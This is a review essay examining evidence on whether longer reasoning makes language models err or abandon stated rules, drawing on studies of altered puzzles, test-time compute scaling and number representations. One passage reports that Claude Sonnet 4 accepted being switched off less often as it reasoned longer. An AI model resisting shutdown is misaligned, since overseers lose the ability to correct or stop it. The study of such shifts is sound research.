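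None of this affects the fall in Qwen3-235B's overall accuracy, which is better evidence that something went wrong. But the 80 puzzles come from only ten ideas, an average of eight per idea. If a model changes its approach to one idea, it may gain or lose all eight puzzles, which would move its accuracy by 10 percentage points. Three such losses would be enough to explain Qwen3-235B's 26.5-point drop. Running each puzzle 16 times makes the results for those puzzles more precise, but it doesn't add any new ideas.

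Some of the model pairs also differ in more than whether the model reasons before answering. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were trained differently from the models beside them in the table, and ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini are different products. Only the four models whose thinking can be switched on and off give a reasonably clean comparison. Two of those are Qwen3 models, so the large drops with high registration rates may reflect something specific to Qwen3.

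Some answers are also open to dispute. To settle ambiguous puzzles, Jang and colleagues sometimes added an instruction such as "find the simplest valid solution", but people can disagree about what is simplest. One puzzle is to work out the fewest inspections needed to find a secret scroll "whose position is known". The answer key gives one, but a reader could just as well answer zero, because finding a scroll whose position is already known requires no inspection.

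The mathematics half has more serious errors. Of the six altered problems that the paper prints as samples, three have faulty answers. One asks for all real numbers *x* such that

(*x*² + 2*x* + 1) / (*x*² − 1) = 2

The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is correct. Another faulty problem is to find the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*) / *ghi*, where the letters stand for the whole numbers from 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive. The key gives 1/36, using 2 to 7 for the first six letters. Using 1 to 6 gives (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) / (7 × 8 × 9) = 6/504 = 1/84, which is smaller. The remaining one is to find the least possible value of *a* + *b*, where *b* can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because *b* can always be closer to 1.

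Six samples are too few to estimate the error rate for all 84 problems. But faulty answer keys mark correct solutions wrong, which could most affect the models that are better at math, usually the reasoning models. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B scored 72.8% on original AIME problems and 29.6% on the altered ones. A general lack of mathematical ability is unlikely to explain this gap, but errors in the answer key may explain some of it.

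### Do other altered puzzles show the same thing?

Reasoning models produced different results on a larger set of puzzles. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles by hand to make the answers obvious. They call the edited versions "unpuzzles". Four people graded the models' answers.

One original puzzle involves 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, and proving it takes some work. The unpuzzle changes the 13 to 15, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and they all become maroon.

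Every model did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |

The reasoning models generally did better on the easy versions, the opposite of the main ReasoningTrap result. But on a subset of 64 unpuzzles, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53% and its thinking version scored 36%. So o1 and o3 may have done better partly because they are stronger models overall.

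Malek and colleagues also tested reworded versions of those 64 unpuzzles, which kept the logic but changed the setting so that the problems no longer looked like the famous puzzles. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All nine models did better on the reworded versions, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%.

In about a fifth of its solutions to the unpuzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer that closely followed the solution to the original puzzle. On the chameleon unpuzzle, it answered correctly but used the original's elaborate argument and never described the simple pairing. These results are good evidence that a familiar problem can lead a model toward the wrong solution. They are weaker evidence that a model overrides a condition it has understood, because an unpuzzle may differ from the original by only a couple of characters and the model may never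 register the change.

### Models from 2026

No published study appears to have rerun ReasoningTrap on models from 2026. The nearest test is *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which covers nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It takes 30 riddles and removes the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

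The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people, who each answered six riddles, got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted well, but every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of all its answers to the altered riddles.

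Fascendini and colleagues report using no extended reasoning mode for any model, so the failure doesn't require a long chain of thought, although one might make it more or less common. They also tested whether the models could complete each original riddle word for word from its first 40%. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Because the models gave only a one-sentence explanation with each answer, the results don't show whether they noticed the change before looking for a trick.

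*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test of Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 short problems about logic and circuits, some of which explicitly redefined a standard symbol. In logic, *AB* normally means "*A* and *B*", and *A* + *B* means "*A* or *B*". One prompt stated that *AB* would mean *A* + *B* and asked for a simpler form of *AB* + *A*′*B*, where *A*′ means "not *A*". Under the new definition, the expression is always true. ChatGPT and Gemini used the standard meaning and answered *B*, while Claude followed the prompt.

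Claude failed on a different redefinition. The prompt described a NAND gate, a basic circuit component, as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. An AND gate behaves this way, and a real NAND gate does the opposite. ChatGPT accepted the prompt's definition, but Claude rejected it and used the standard one. Claude must have registered the definition to reject it, so this is a clearer case of overriding than the other two models' errors.

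Judging by the accuracy figures, only seven prompts tested redefinitions, and Claude and ChatGPT each failed one while Gemini failed two. Thota and colleagues recorded one response per prompt, so these results show that overriding can occur in newer models but are weak evidence of how often it does.

### When a prompt deserves doubt

Claude's answer about the NAND gate might have been useful. Someone who describes a NAND gate as an AND gate may have made a mistake, and a good engineer would probably mention it. Users make typos and leave out information, so a model that followed every prompt literally would sometimes give useless answers.

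In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested models on problems where doubt is justified. They altered ordinary mathematics problems to create 1,129 flawed ones, with missing information, impossible assumptions or contradictory conditions, and gave them to 19 models. In one problem, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two-thirds on rent, donates three-quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700. After the donation he has only $500, so he can't give her $700. A model without long reasoning answered that he had −$200 left. A reasoning model went back and forth for more than 14,000 tokens.

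DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers, giving full credit for identifying the flaw and half credit for partly identifying it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.5%, against 59.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and 60.7% for GPT-4o. Grok-3's reasoning version did best, at 89.1%. The ranking of these four stayed the same when Ma and colleagues counted only flawed problems whose original versions the model could solve. Questioning the prompt is valuable here, although it does harm in ReasoningTrap. It also takes more computation, since reasoning models rechecked and repeated themselves much more on flawed problems than on sound ones.

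Asking whether the prompt has a coherent answer when taken literally partly reconciles the two results. Permanently infertile rabbits don't breed, so the literal answer is one pair and the model doesn't need to change the condition. Zaid's spending is impossible as described, so a model should point that out. This test can't catch every mistake, because a typo may produce a different problem that still makes sense. For example, someone could conceivably write "permanently" when they meant "temporarily".

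Even then, the model can answer the question as written and add one sentence saying that a different reading would give the Fibonacci sequence. If the model changes the condition without saying so, a user who meant what they wrote gets a wrong answer and may not realize why.

Models can be made more suspicious without becoming much less accurate on ordinary problems. When Ma and colleagues added an instruction to solve the problems "with criticism", Qwen2.5-7B's score for detecting flaws rose from 43.6% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on the original problems fell from 88.4% to 87.0%. A distilled 7-billion-parameter version of R1 gained 6.4 points in detection and lost 2.1 in accuracy. But Ma and colleagues did not try the instruction on sound problems with an unusual condition, such as the infertile rabbits, where added suspicion seems most likely to do harm.

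## Does longer reasoning cause the error?

When a model states a rule, keeps reasoning and then breaks the rule, the extra reasoning may have caused the error. Wrong answers tend to come with longer traces, but this correlation doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors. A hard question can produce both a long trace and a wrong answer, and so can an early mistake that the model spends thousands of tokens trying to fix.

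In Herbold's SortBench plot, DeepSeek-r1's unreadable outputs had the longest traces on average. Herbold concluded that long reasoning pushes the instruction too far from the output. However, the plot combines lists of every length. A 256-item list takes much more text to sort than a 2-item list and gives the model many more chances to drop an item or break the format, so long lists could have caused both the long traces and the errors.

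Some of DeepSeek-r1's runs were probably long because they had already gone wrong. When the model looked for an equation behind a list of integers, its mistake was starting the search, which then added tokens. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports a similar explanation from earlier work, that short answers come from runs that start on a correct path, while long ones come from runs that start badly and struggle to recover. It also describes runs in which a model has the right answer, fails to confirm it, and keeps reasoning until it reaches a wrong one. Stopping early would save the right answer in those runs, but it wouldn't help runs that were wrong from the start.

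Comparing several runs on the same question removes the effect of difficulty. To rule out early mistakes as well, researchers have to control the length themselves, for example by requesting more reasoning or cutting it off.

### Requested budgets and ranked runs

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning in two ways. The title refers to accuracy falling as reasoning gets longer. They tested nine models from 2025: three from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

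In the "controlled" setup, the researchers requested a reasoning budget. For Claude and the open models, the prompt combined a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink" with a token limit, and a budget of zero turned thinking off. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. Each model attempted every question three times at every budget, so harder questions can't explain a difference between budgets. Early mistakes can't explain it either, because the researchers chose the budget before each run.

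Asking for longer reasoning may still change more than its length. A word like "ultrathink" could lead a model to treat a trivial question as a trick question. The models also followed the budgets only loosely, although they all wrote more when asked to.

In the "natural" setup, the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis and didn't mention a budget, so budget wording couldn't mislead the model. Gema and colleagues sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy at each rank. Every question contributes one response to each rank, so differences in question difficulty again can't explain differences in accuracy between ranks.

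But the ranking can't show whether length caused the errors or whether some runs were long because they went wrong. Suppose four runs count two pieces of fruit immediately and the fifth starts an unnecessary probability calculation. The fifth will be the longest and the most likely to be wrong, but we can't tell from the ranking whether the model would have answered correctly if it had stopped sooner.

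### Apples, oranges and paradoxes

The simplest task began with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ended by asking how many fruits you have. The answer was always 2. The researchers put one to five distractors between the opening sentence and the question. The distractors were numerical in one version, such as a friend's riddle giving a 61% probability that the fruits are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange, and snippets of Python code in another. Each version had 2,500 questions.

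All the models were nearly perfect on the numerical version with little or no reasoning. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both setups. With five distractors in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the researchers ranked its runs by length, but it showed no such drop when they requested larger budgets. This is the pattern to expect if R1's longest runs were mostly ones that had gone wrong, although its traces may also have varied less in length under requested budgets.

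In some traces, the model focused on the distractors, considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and answered wrongly. This looks like harmful overthinking, but the model had not necessarily settled on the right answer when it considered it.

Gema and colleagues also wrote 812 trivial questions in the style of famous paradoxes. One states that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Claude Opus 4 and R1 got worse with longer reasoning in both setups, while o3 stayed fairly stable when the researchers ranked its runs. The models typically began by noting the resemblance to the paradox, then applied its complicated solution.

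With requested budgets, adding distractors to the paradox questions tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues think the distractors made the paradox harder to recognize. Their explanation fits what Malek and colleagues found when they reworded their unpuzzles, and it suggests that irrelevant text does less harm than a misleading resemblance to a known puzzle.

### Grades and logic puzzles

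The remaining tasks were less artificial. In one, the models predicted a student's grade from 0 to 10, using facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. When Claude Opus 4 answered without reasoning, its predictions depended mainly on study time. With larger reasoning budgets, they depended more on sleep and stress and became less accurate. Putting 8 or 16 example students in the prompt largely fixed this. Every model's errors shrank, and Opus 4 kept relying on study time at all budgets.

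The other task used 200 "zebra puzzles" from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, in which the solver uses a long list of clues to work out which person has which food, hobby or job, on grids from 5×5 to 8×8. In the ranked runs, Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 all became less accurate as reasoning length increased, and R1's accuracy fell the most. In the shortest runs, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they often tried many possible arrangements and kept rechecking deductions they had already made.

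The puzzle result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's strategy could determine both the length of its reasoning and its answer. The model might work systematically in one run and haphazardly in another. The 16,000-token reasoning limit may also matter. Gema and colleagues estimate that even an 8×8 grid takes only about 6,400 tokens if the model never backtracks, but a run that backtracks repeatedly could reach the limit before the model finishes the puzzle.

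Here are the trends for the three models that Gema and colleagues describe in most detail. "Unclear" means accuracy changed, but within the margin of error or in no steady direction.

| Task | Setup | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | Requested | Fell to 85–90% | Stable | No clear fall |
| Counting, numerical distractors | Ranked | Fell to 85–90% | Fell slightly | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
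| Counting, code distractors | Requested | Fell to about 80% | Rose | Stable |
| Counting, code distractors | Ranked | Fell less | Rose with one distractor, unclear with more | Stable |
| Grades, no examples | Requested | Fell | Unclear | Fell in part |
| Grades, no examples | Ranked | Flat or unclear | Flat or unclear | Flat or unclear |
| Logic puzzles | Requested | Rose, fell, then recovered | Unclear, but rose on 8×8 grids | Fell |
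| Logic puzzles | Ranked | Fell | Fell | Fell most |

### Where accuracy held up or improved

The table contains almost as many flat, unclear or rising results as falling ones. When the distractors were code, o3's accuracy rose with higher effort at every number of distractors, although it was lower overall than on the numerical version. o3 also improved on the 8×8 puzzles, which were the largest grids but the only ones without distracting clues. Gema and colleagues left those clues out to keep the prompts short. Qwen3-32B's grade predictions improved with larger budgets, while those of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse.

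Gema and colleagues tried four standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K and GSM-IC, and accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. GSM-IC adds irrelevant sentences to grade-school word problems, so a distractor in the prompt isn't enough by itself to make long reasoning harmful. Longer reasoning also did little damage on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

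Gema and colleagues built their own tasks because the existing ones showed no decline. Their results are good evidence that longer reasoning can hurt, but they don't measure how often it does in ordinary use. They also ran 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to AI risk, where the trends were mostly flat or unclear. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted being switched off in 60% of its responses without reasoning and in 47% with the most reasoning. Such questions have no correct answer, so this is a change in behavior rather than an error.

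*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the five-run ranking on other tests, with and without distractors, which are misleading material added to the prompts. Without distractors, accuracy fell with length on BBQ, a test of social bias, and on a short version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. It rose with length on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, and on a simulated retail help desk. With distractors, accuracy fell with length on all four tests and in every model the researchers tried. This extends the finding to more realistic tasks, but it relies on ranking alone, so the result may partly reflect runs that were long because they had already gone wrong.

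How much length affects accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the length of each response with the average length of correct responses to the same question. On easy questions, accuracy was high at nearly every length and dipped only slightly in the longest responses. On questions that the model could sometimes solve, accuracy peaked near or just below the average length and was lower for shorter and longer responses. On the hardest questions, accuracy was low at every length. So for a task that a model almost always gets right, length by itself should make little difference, unless something in the prompt gives the model a reason to change its answer.

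The best length varies between models too. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-32B got 75% of easier problems right when its traces were short and 63% when they were long. On harder problems, it got 22% right with short traces and 45% with long ones. Qwen3-235B, which the researchers ran as a non-reasoning model, did better with short traces on both easier and harder problems. These figures compare different problems, so differences in difficulty may still explain some of the gaps.

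### Failed attempts inside the trace

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. For most models, shorter traces were more often correct than longer traces on the same question. The link was clearest on hard mathematics problems and mixed on easy ones, where some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces.

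They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a graph and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The share of steps that were abandoned predicted wrong answers better than length did, in every model and on both tests.

To test whether failed attempts reduced accuracy, Feng and colleagues edited traces that had ended in a wrong answer, 80 from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B. They cut each trace right after a failed attempt and had the model continue from there eight times. They did the same after deleting the failed attempt, and again after replacing it with a short summary. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

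| Model and attempt | Attempt kept | Attempt deleted | Summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed attempt | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed attempt | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed attempt | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed attempt | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the failed attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, so text the model had already rejected was still affecting what it wrote next. This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the trace and kept the question the same. The effect is probably smaller on a typical run, since all these traces had ended in wrong answers and their failed attempts may have been worse than usual.

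The summaries help separate the effect of length from that of content. For R1, a summary of the failed attempt did almost no harm, which suggests that the length or detail of the full text was the problem. For GPT-OSS-120B, a summary of the first failed attempt did nearly as much harm as the full text, so the content seems to matter more in that case.

Feng and colleagues offer another experiment as causal evidence, but it is less convincing. They sampled 64 responses to each question. Picking the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick, and picking the shortest also helped most models. But choosing among finished responses doesn't change any of them, so the experiment shows only that the two measures predict correct answers.

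### Wordiness and second thoughts

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to keep runs that go astray out of the comparison. They sampled many responses from each of 25 models and paired a shorter response with one at least 1.5 times as long. Both had to answer the same question and follow the same plan, as judged by a language model that compared them with the numbers hidden.

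Before the pairing, longer responses from one small Qwen3 model were less accurate (the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252). This penalty almost disappeared after the pairing. On MATH-500, longer responses were 0.5 points less accurate in 13 independently trained reasoning models and 1.9 points more accurate in five distilled versions of R1, the family that includes the model in SortBench. Where the extra tokens helped, they tended to contain checks of the work, while restating or elaborating a point made no difference.

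Wang and Reid conclude that the apparent length penalty disappears once the plan is fixed. This holds for wordiness, but fixing the plan also excludes cases in which more reasoning leads the model to change its plan. DeepSeek-r1's number-word errors are such cases, so a comparison limited to runs that kept to alphabetical order would leave them out.

In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid had models lengthen solutions without changing the reasoning. The effect depended on the task. All four models tested did better with the longer version at joining letters from a list of words, but one Qwen3 model lost 20.6 points on questions about whether a coin lands heads up after several flips. Padding short solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning left accuracy about the same in six models. However, the padded solutions averaged only about 119 words, far fewer than a typical reasoning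 trace.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, argue that the structure of a reasoning chain matters more than its length. They converted traces from five reasoning models into trees, with a new branch wherever the model backtracked or tried something else. They then trained one program to predict from length alone whether an answer was right, and another to predict it from the tree. Half the answers in each test were right, so guessing would score 50%.

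On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, length alone was 63.0% accurate at predicting whether DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, and the tree was 75.9% accurate. On programming problems, both were 81.8% accurate. Across all the models and tests, the trees were 5.6 points more accurate on average. Too much branching in a trace was a common sign of a wrong answer.

Length may predict errors better than this comparison suggests. The length-based program could learn only that longer traces are steadily better or worse, so it would miss a pattern in which medium lengths are best. Jiang and colleagues also mixed different questions, so either program could have been detecting hard questions. Their results help predict errors but don't show what causes them.

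### Cutting the reasoning off

The most direct test is to stop a model partway and see whether it does better. Jang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B on the altered mathematics problems in ReasoningTrap. When the trace reached a set number of tokens, they added a sentence saying that time was limited and that the model had to answer now. They ran the same test on the original problems. The results are in percent:

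| Problems | Token limit | Altered version | Original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 2,000 | 51.5 | 28.7 |
| AIME | 6,000 | 39.7 | 50.0 |
| AIME | 10,000 | 36.0 | 57.4 |
| AIME | No forced stop | 29.6 | 72.8 |
| MATH500 | 2,000 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| MATH500 | 4,000 | 36.0 | 76.5 |
| MATH500 | 6,000 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| MATH500 | No forced stop | 30.6 | 85.5 |

Accuracy fell on the altered problems and rose on the originals with every increase in the token limit. Early mistakes can't explain the drop, because the model reasoned in the same way up to the cut. It answered about half of the altered AIME problems correctly when cut off at 2,000 tokens, but fewer than a third when it stopped on its own. Between those two points, it must have lost many more right answers than it gained.

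The AIME figures come from only 34 problems and have margins of error of roughly 6 to 8 points, but the 22-point gap is much larger than those margins. The wording used to cut the reasoning short is a bigger concern. Telling a model that time is limited might steer it toward the plainest reading of a problem, which is usually the right one in ReasoningTrap.

Errors in the answer key could also favor quick answers. On the faulty equation described in the previous section, a model that answers quickly may give both of the key's solutions, while one that checks them will reject −1 and be marked wrong. If many of the altered problems have flaws like this, part of the measured benefit of stopping early comes from errors in the key.

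Brief reasoning was not clearly better than none. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-32B scored 43.4% on the altered AIME problems, 8 points lower than with the 2,000-token limit. On the altered MATH500 problems it scored 47.1%, 5 points higher than with the limit.

### Trace length and format rules

Format rules differ from altered mathematics problems, and Fu and colleagues tested the effect of length on them directly with MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with one to three checkable rules attached, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. They report "hard accuracy", the share of prompts on which a model followed every rule, and "soft accuracy", the average share of rules it followed.

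For three models, both measures were lower in responses with longer traces. Like Herbold's plot, this comparison does not rule out problem difficulty as the cause. Harder problems usually need longer traces, and models followed the rules most often on GSM8K, the easiest of the five sources of problems.

In their other experiments, they controlled the length of the reasoning. In one, they inserted the word "Wait" each time a distilled version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters was about to stop reasoning. As the number of insertions rose from 2 to 8, the model's soft accuracy on the GSM8K problems fell steadily. Neither difficulty nor early mistakes can explain this drop. But "Wait" also suggests that something is wrong with the reasoning so far, so the drop may be larger than the same amount of ordinary reasoning would cause.

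In the other experiment, they continued the reinforcement learning of the same small model with different limits on the length of its responses. A response that ran past the limit earned no reward, which encouraged shorter reasoning. The results are again in percent:

| Training limit | All rules followed | Average share of rules followed | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
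| 1,000 tokens | 19.1 | 39.9 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 35.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 34.1 | 39.8 |

Fu and colleagues describe this as a consistent decline in rule-following, though hard accuracy rose slightly between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The difference between the shortest and longest limits is 20 prompts out of 420, which could be chance, and they report only one training run for each limit. The model also followed rules poorly under every condition. The experiment fits the idea that training for longer reasoning weakens rule-following, but it needs to be repeated on a model that follows most of its rules to begin with.

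### Effort settings in 2026

Many newer models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason, which makes this kind of comparison easy. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi reviews Anthropic's system card for that model and reports that too much thinking made it give more wrong answers on 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult factual questions. Two other tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, showed the same pattern. In many cases, higher effort turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer. The review gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

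A model that first says it doesn't know and later guesses wrongly has failed differently from one that loses a right answer, because it never had the answer. More reasoning probably gives it time to find a plausible candidate and build a case for offering it. The extra effort still harms a user who can't check the answer, and thezvi advises against high effort in such cases.

In other 2026 results, however, higher reasoning effort mostly helped or made little difference. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's document for the next version, reports that the model's score on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam rose from 43.0% at low effort to 55.4% at the second-highest setting, then slipped to 54.7% at the highest. The 0.7-point drop may well be chance, but it suggests that the last increase in effort didn't help. GPT-5 also ordered historical events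 better at higher effort, and effort made little difference to the two GPT-OSS models on DNR Bench.

No one seems to have published a replication of Gema and colleagues' requested-budget experiments using the strongest models of late 2026. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that longer reasoning does not by itself improve answers. Extra computation helps when it produces different, relevant lines of reasoning and the system can reliably judge them.

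### How far the causal claim holds

Longer reasoning does cause some errors. Claude Opus 4 miscounted two pieces of fruit more often when researchers asked it to think longer, and Qwen3-32B gave wrong answers to problems it could have answered correctly after 2,000 tokens. Both prompts contained something that could mislead the model, either irrelevant numbers or a close resemblance to a known problem. On plain arithmetic, which has no such cues, longer reasoning caused no visible drop in accuracy. The evidence therefore suggests that when a prompt contains a misleading cue, longer reasoning gives the cue more chances to change the answer, at least in some models.

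The values of number words are such a cue, so long reasoning plausibly caused some of DeepSeek-r1's numerical orderings, but there is no direct evidence that it did. A good test would use lists of a fixed length, vary the reasoning budget, and stop some runs as soon as the model had stated that the words belong in alphabetical order. If the stopped runs returned alphabetical lists and the others returned numerical ones, the extra reasoning would be the cause. If both returned numerical lists, the model would have failed to apply the rule it stated even without the extra reasoning.

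## Why a model drops a rule it has stated

Longer reasoning may give a misleading cue more chances to change an answer, but that doesn't explain why the cue overrides a rule the model has already stated. Four explanations have some evidence from other tasks, though no one seems to have tested them on SortBench's number words. The value of a number word may compete with its spelling, the instruction may lose influence as the trace grows, a wrong first guess may make the model keep checking its answer, or training on hard problems may leave the model with habits that don't suit easy ones.

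### When a number is also a string

The digits 911 can be a quantity or a phone number, and a language model has to work out which from the surrounding text. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues tested how well models distinguish the two uses in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025). They asked six models, none of them reasoning models, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the six, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70B version of Llama 3.1, were also in SortBench.

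The researchers compared the ratings with two kinds of distance. Edit distance depends only on spelling. It is the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, so 100 is one edit from 200, while 199 is three edits from 200. Numeric distance depends only on value:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − exp(−|log *x* − log *y*|)

This gives 0.5 for 100 and 200 but 0.005 for 199 and 200. (The full formula includes a tiny constant to handle zero.) Marjieh and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the ratings each distance accounted for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They did this for plain numbers and for numbers marked as integers or strings in Python's notation, such as int(100) or str(100). The table gives averages for the six models.

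| Marking | Numeric distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .61 | .21 | .73 |
| Integer | .65 | .16 | .72 |
| String | .41 | .31 | .62 |

Marking the numbers as strings moved the ratings toward spelling, but value still accounted for more of the variation than spelling did. If something similar happens during sorting, the value of "ten" could still influence a model that has correctly identified it as a string.

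The .41 may overstate the influence of value. Even when the prompt marked the items as strings, its question about their similarity called them "numbers", which may have encouraged the models to consider value. The two distances also overlap, because numbers that are close in value often share digits, so .41 and .31 add up to more than the .62 for both together. Results also varied widely between models. On unmarked numbers, value accounted for .78 and spelling for .11 in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with .43 and .36 in GPT-4o.

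Marjieh and colleagues found the same mixture inside Llama 3.1 8B. They trained two probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. The edit distance probe's estimates correlated .65 with edit distance and .53 with numeric distance. The numeric distance probe separated the two much better, with correlations of .92 for numeric distance and .39 for edit distance.

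The mixture can cause mistakes. In another test, the models had to choose which of two tubes of a chemical, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of about 785. The right choice is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. Llama 3.1 8B made this kind of mistake on 37% of three-digit problems and Llama 3.1 70B on 11%, while GPT-4o almost never did. In these cases spelling interfered with a judgment about value, which is the reverse of DeepSeek-r1's mistake.

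A better-known mistake is to say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. As decimals, 9.8 is larger, but version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.8, and verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 8. In 2024 Transluce, an AI research lab, found that neurons associated with Bible verses and the date September 11 were active when Llama 3.1 8B made this mistake. When the researchers switched off the Bible-verse neurons, the model got the comparison right more often. Spelling can't be the cause, because comparing the strings character by character puts "9.11" before "9.8", which agrees with the decimal order. The model seems to have been influenced by a familiar way of reading the numbers that the question didn't call for. Number-word sorting still lacks a causal test like switching off neurons.

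All of this concerns digits, but SortBench used number words. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the two formats for the numbers 1 to 9. In BERT, an early language model, digits and words occupied separate regions of the internal representations, but the numbers were arranged similarly within each region, according to their values. A model that reads the word "three" therefore seems to represent its value too. But most of the study's sentences were about quantities, arithmetic or other properties of numbers, and none of its tasks asked about spelling.

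Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found that spelling affected similarity more than value did in 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Of two measurements, the one closer in value to a third was also more similar to it 68% of the time on average, against 50% by chance. The models also often failed to match number words with digits. In one of them, "nine liters" was a weak match even for "9 liters". These results show that value doesn't always outweigh spelling, but they are weak evidence about how a reasoning model sorts, because embedding models are trained differently from models that write text.

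If the number-word errors occur because numeric value competes with alphabetical order, the wrong lists should tend toward numeric order, as they did in the traces Herbold describes. The errors should also become less common, but not disappear, when the prompt names alphabetical order. Weekdays would make a good comparison because they also have a familiar order that isn't alphabetical. If a model sorted weekdays correctly but not number words, the problem would be specific to numbers.

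The main objection is that models that don't reason at length mix value and spelling too, yet Herbold reports that they did not convert the words to numbers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the words very well. The mixture could be the source of the wrong order, but something about long reasoning must make a model more likely to use that order.

### An instruction that fades

One possibility is that the rule loses influence as the trace gets longer. When a language model computes its next token, components called attention heads work in parallel to draw information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much information it draws from that token, and the head's weights add up to 1.

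Li and colleagues, who found that models broke more rules when prompted to reason first, used these weights to look for a cause. They had GPT-4o pick out the words in each prompt that expressed a constraint, such as "do not use any commas". If *C* is the set of tokens in those words, the "constraint attention" in layer *l* of the model at step *t* is

α(*l*, *t*) = (1/|*C*|) Σ *a*ⱼ(*l*, *t*)

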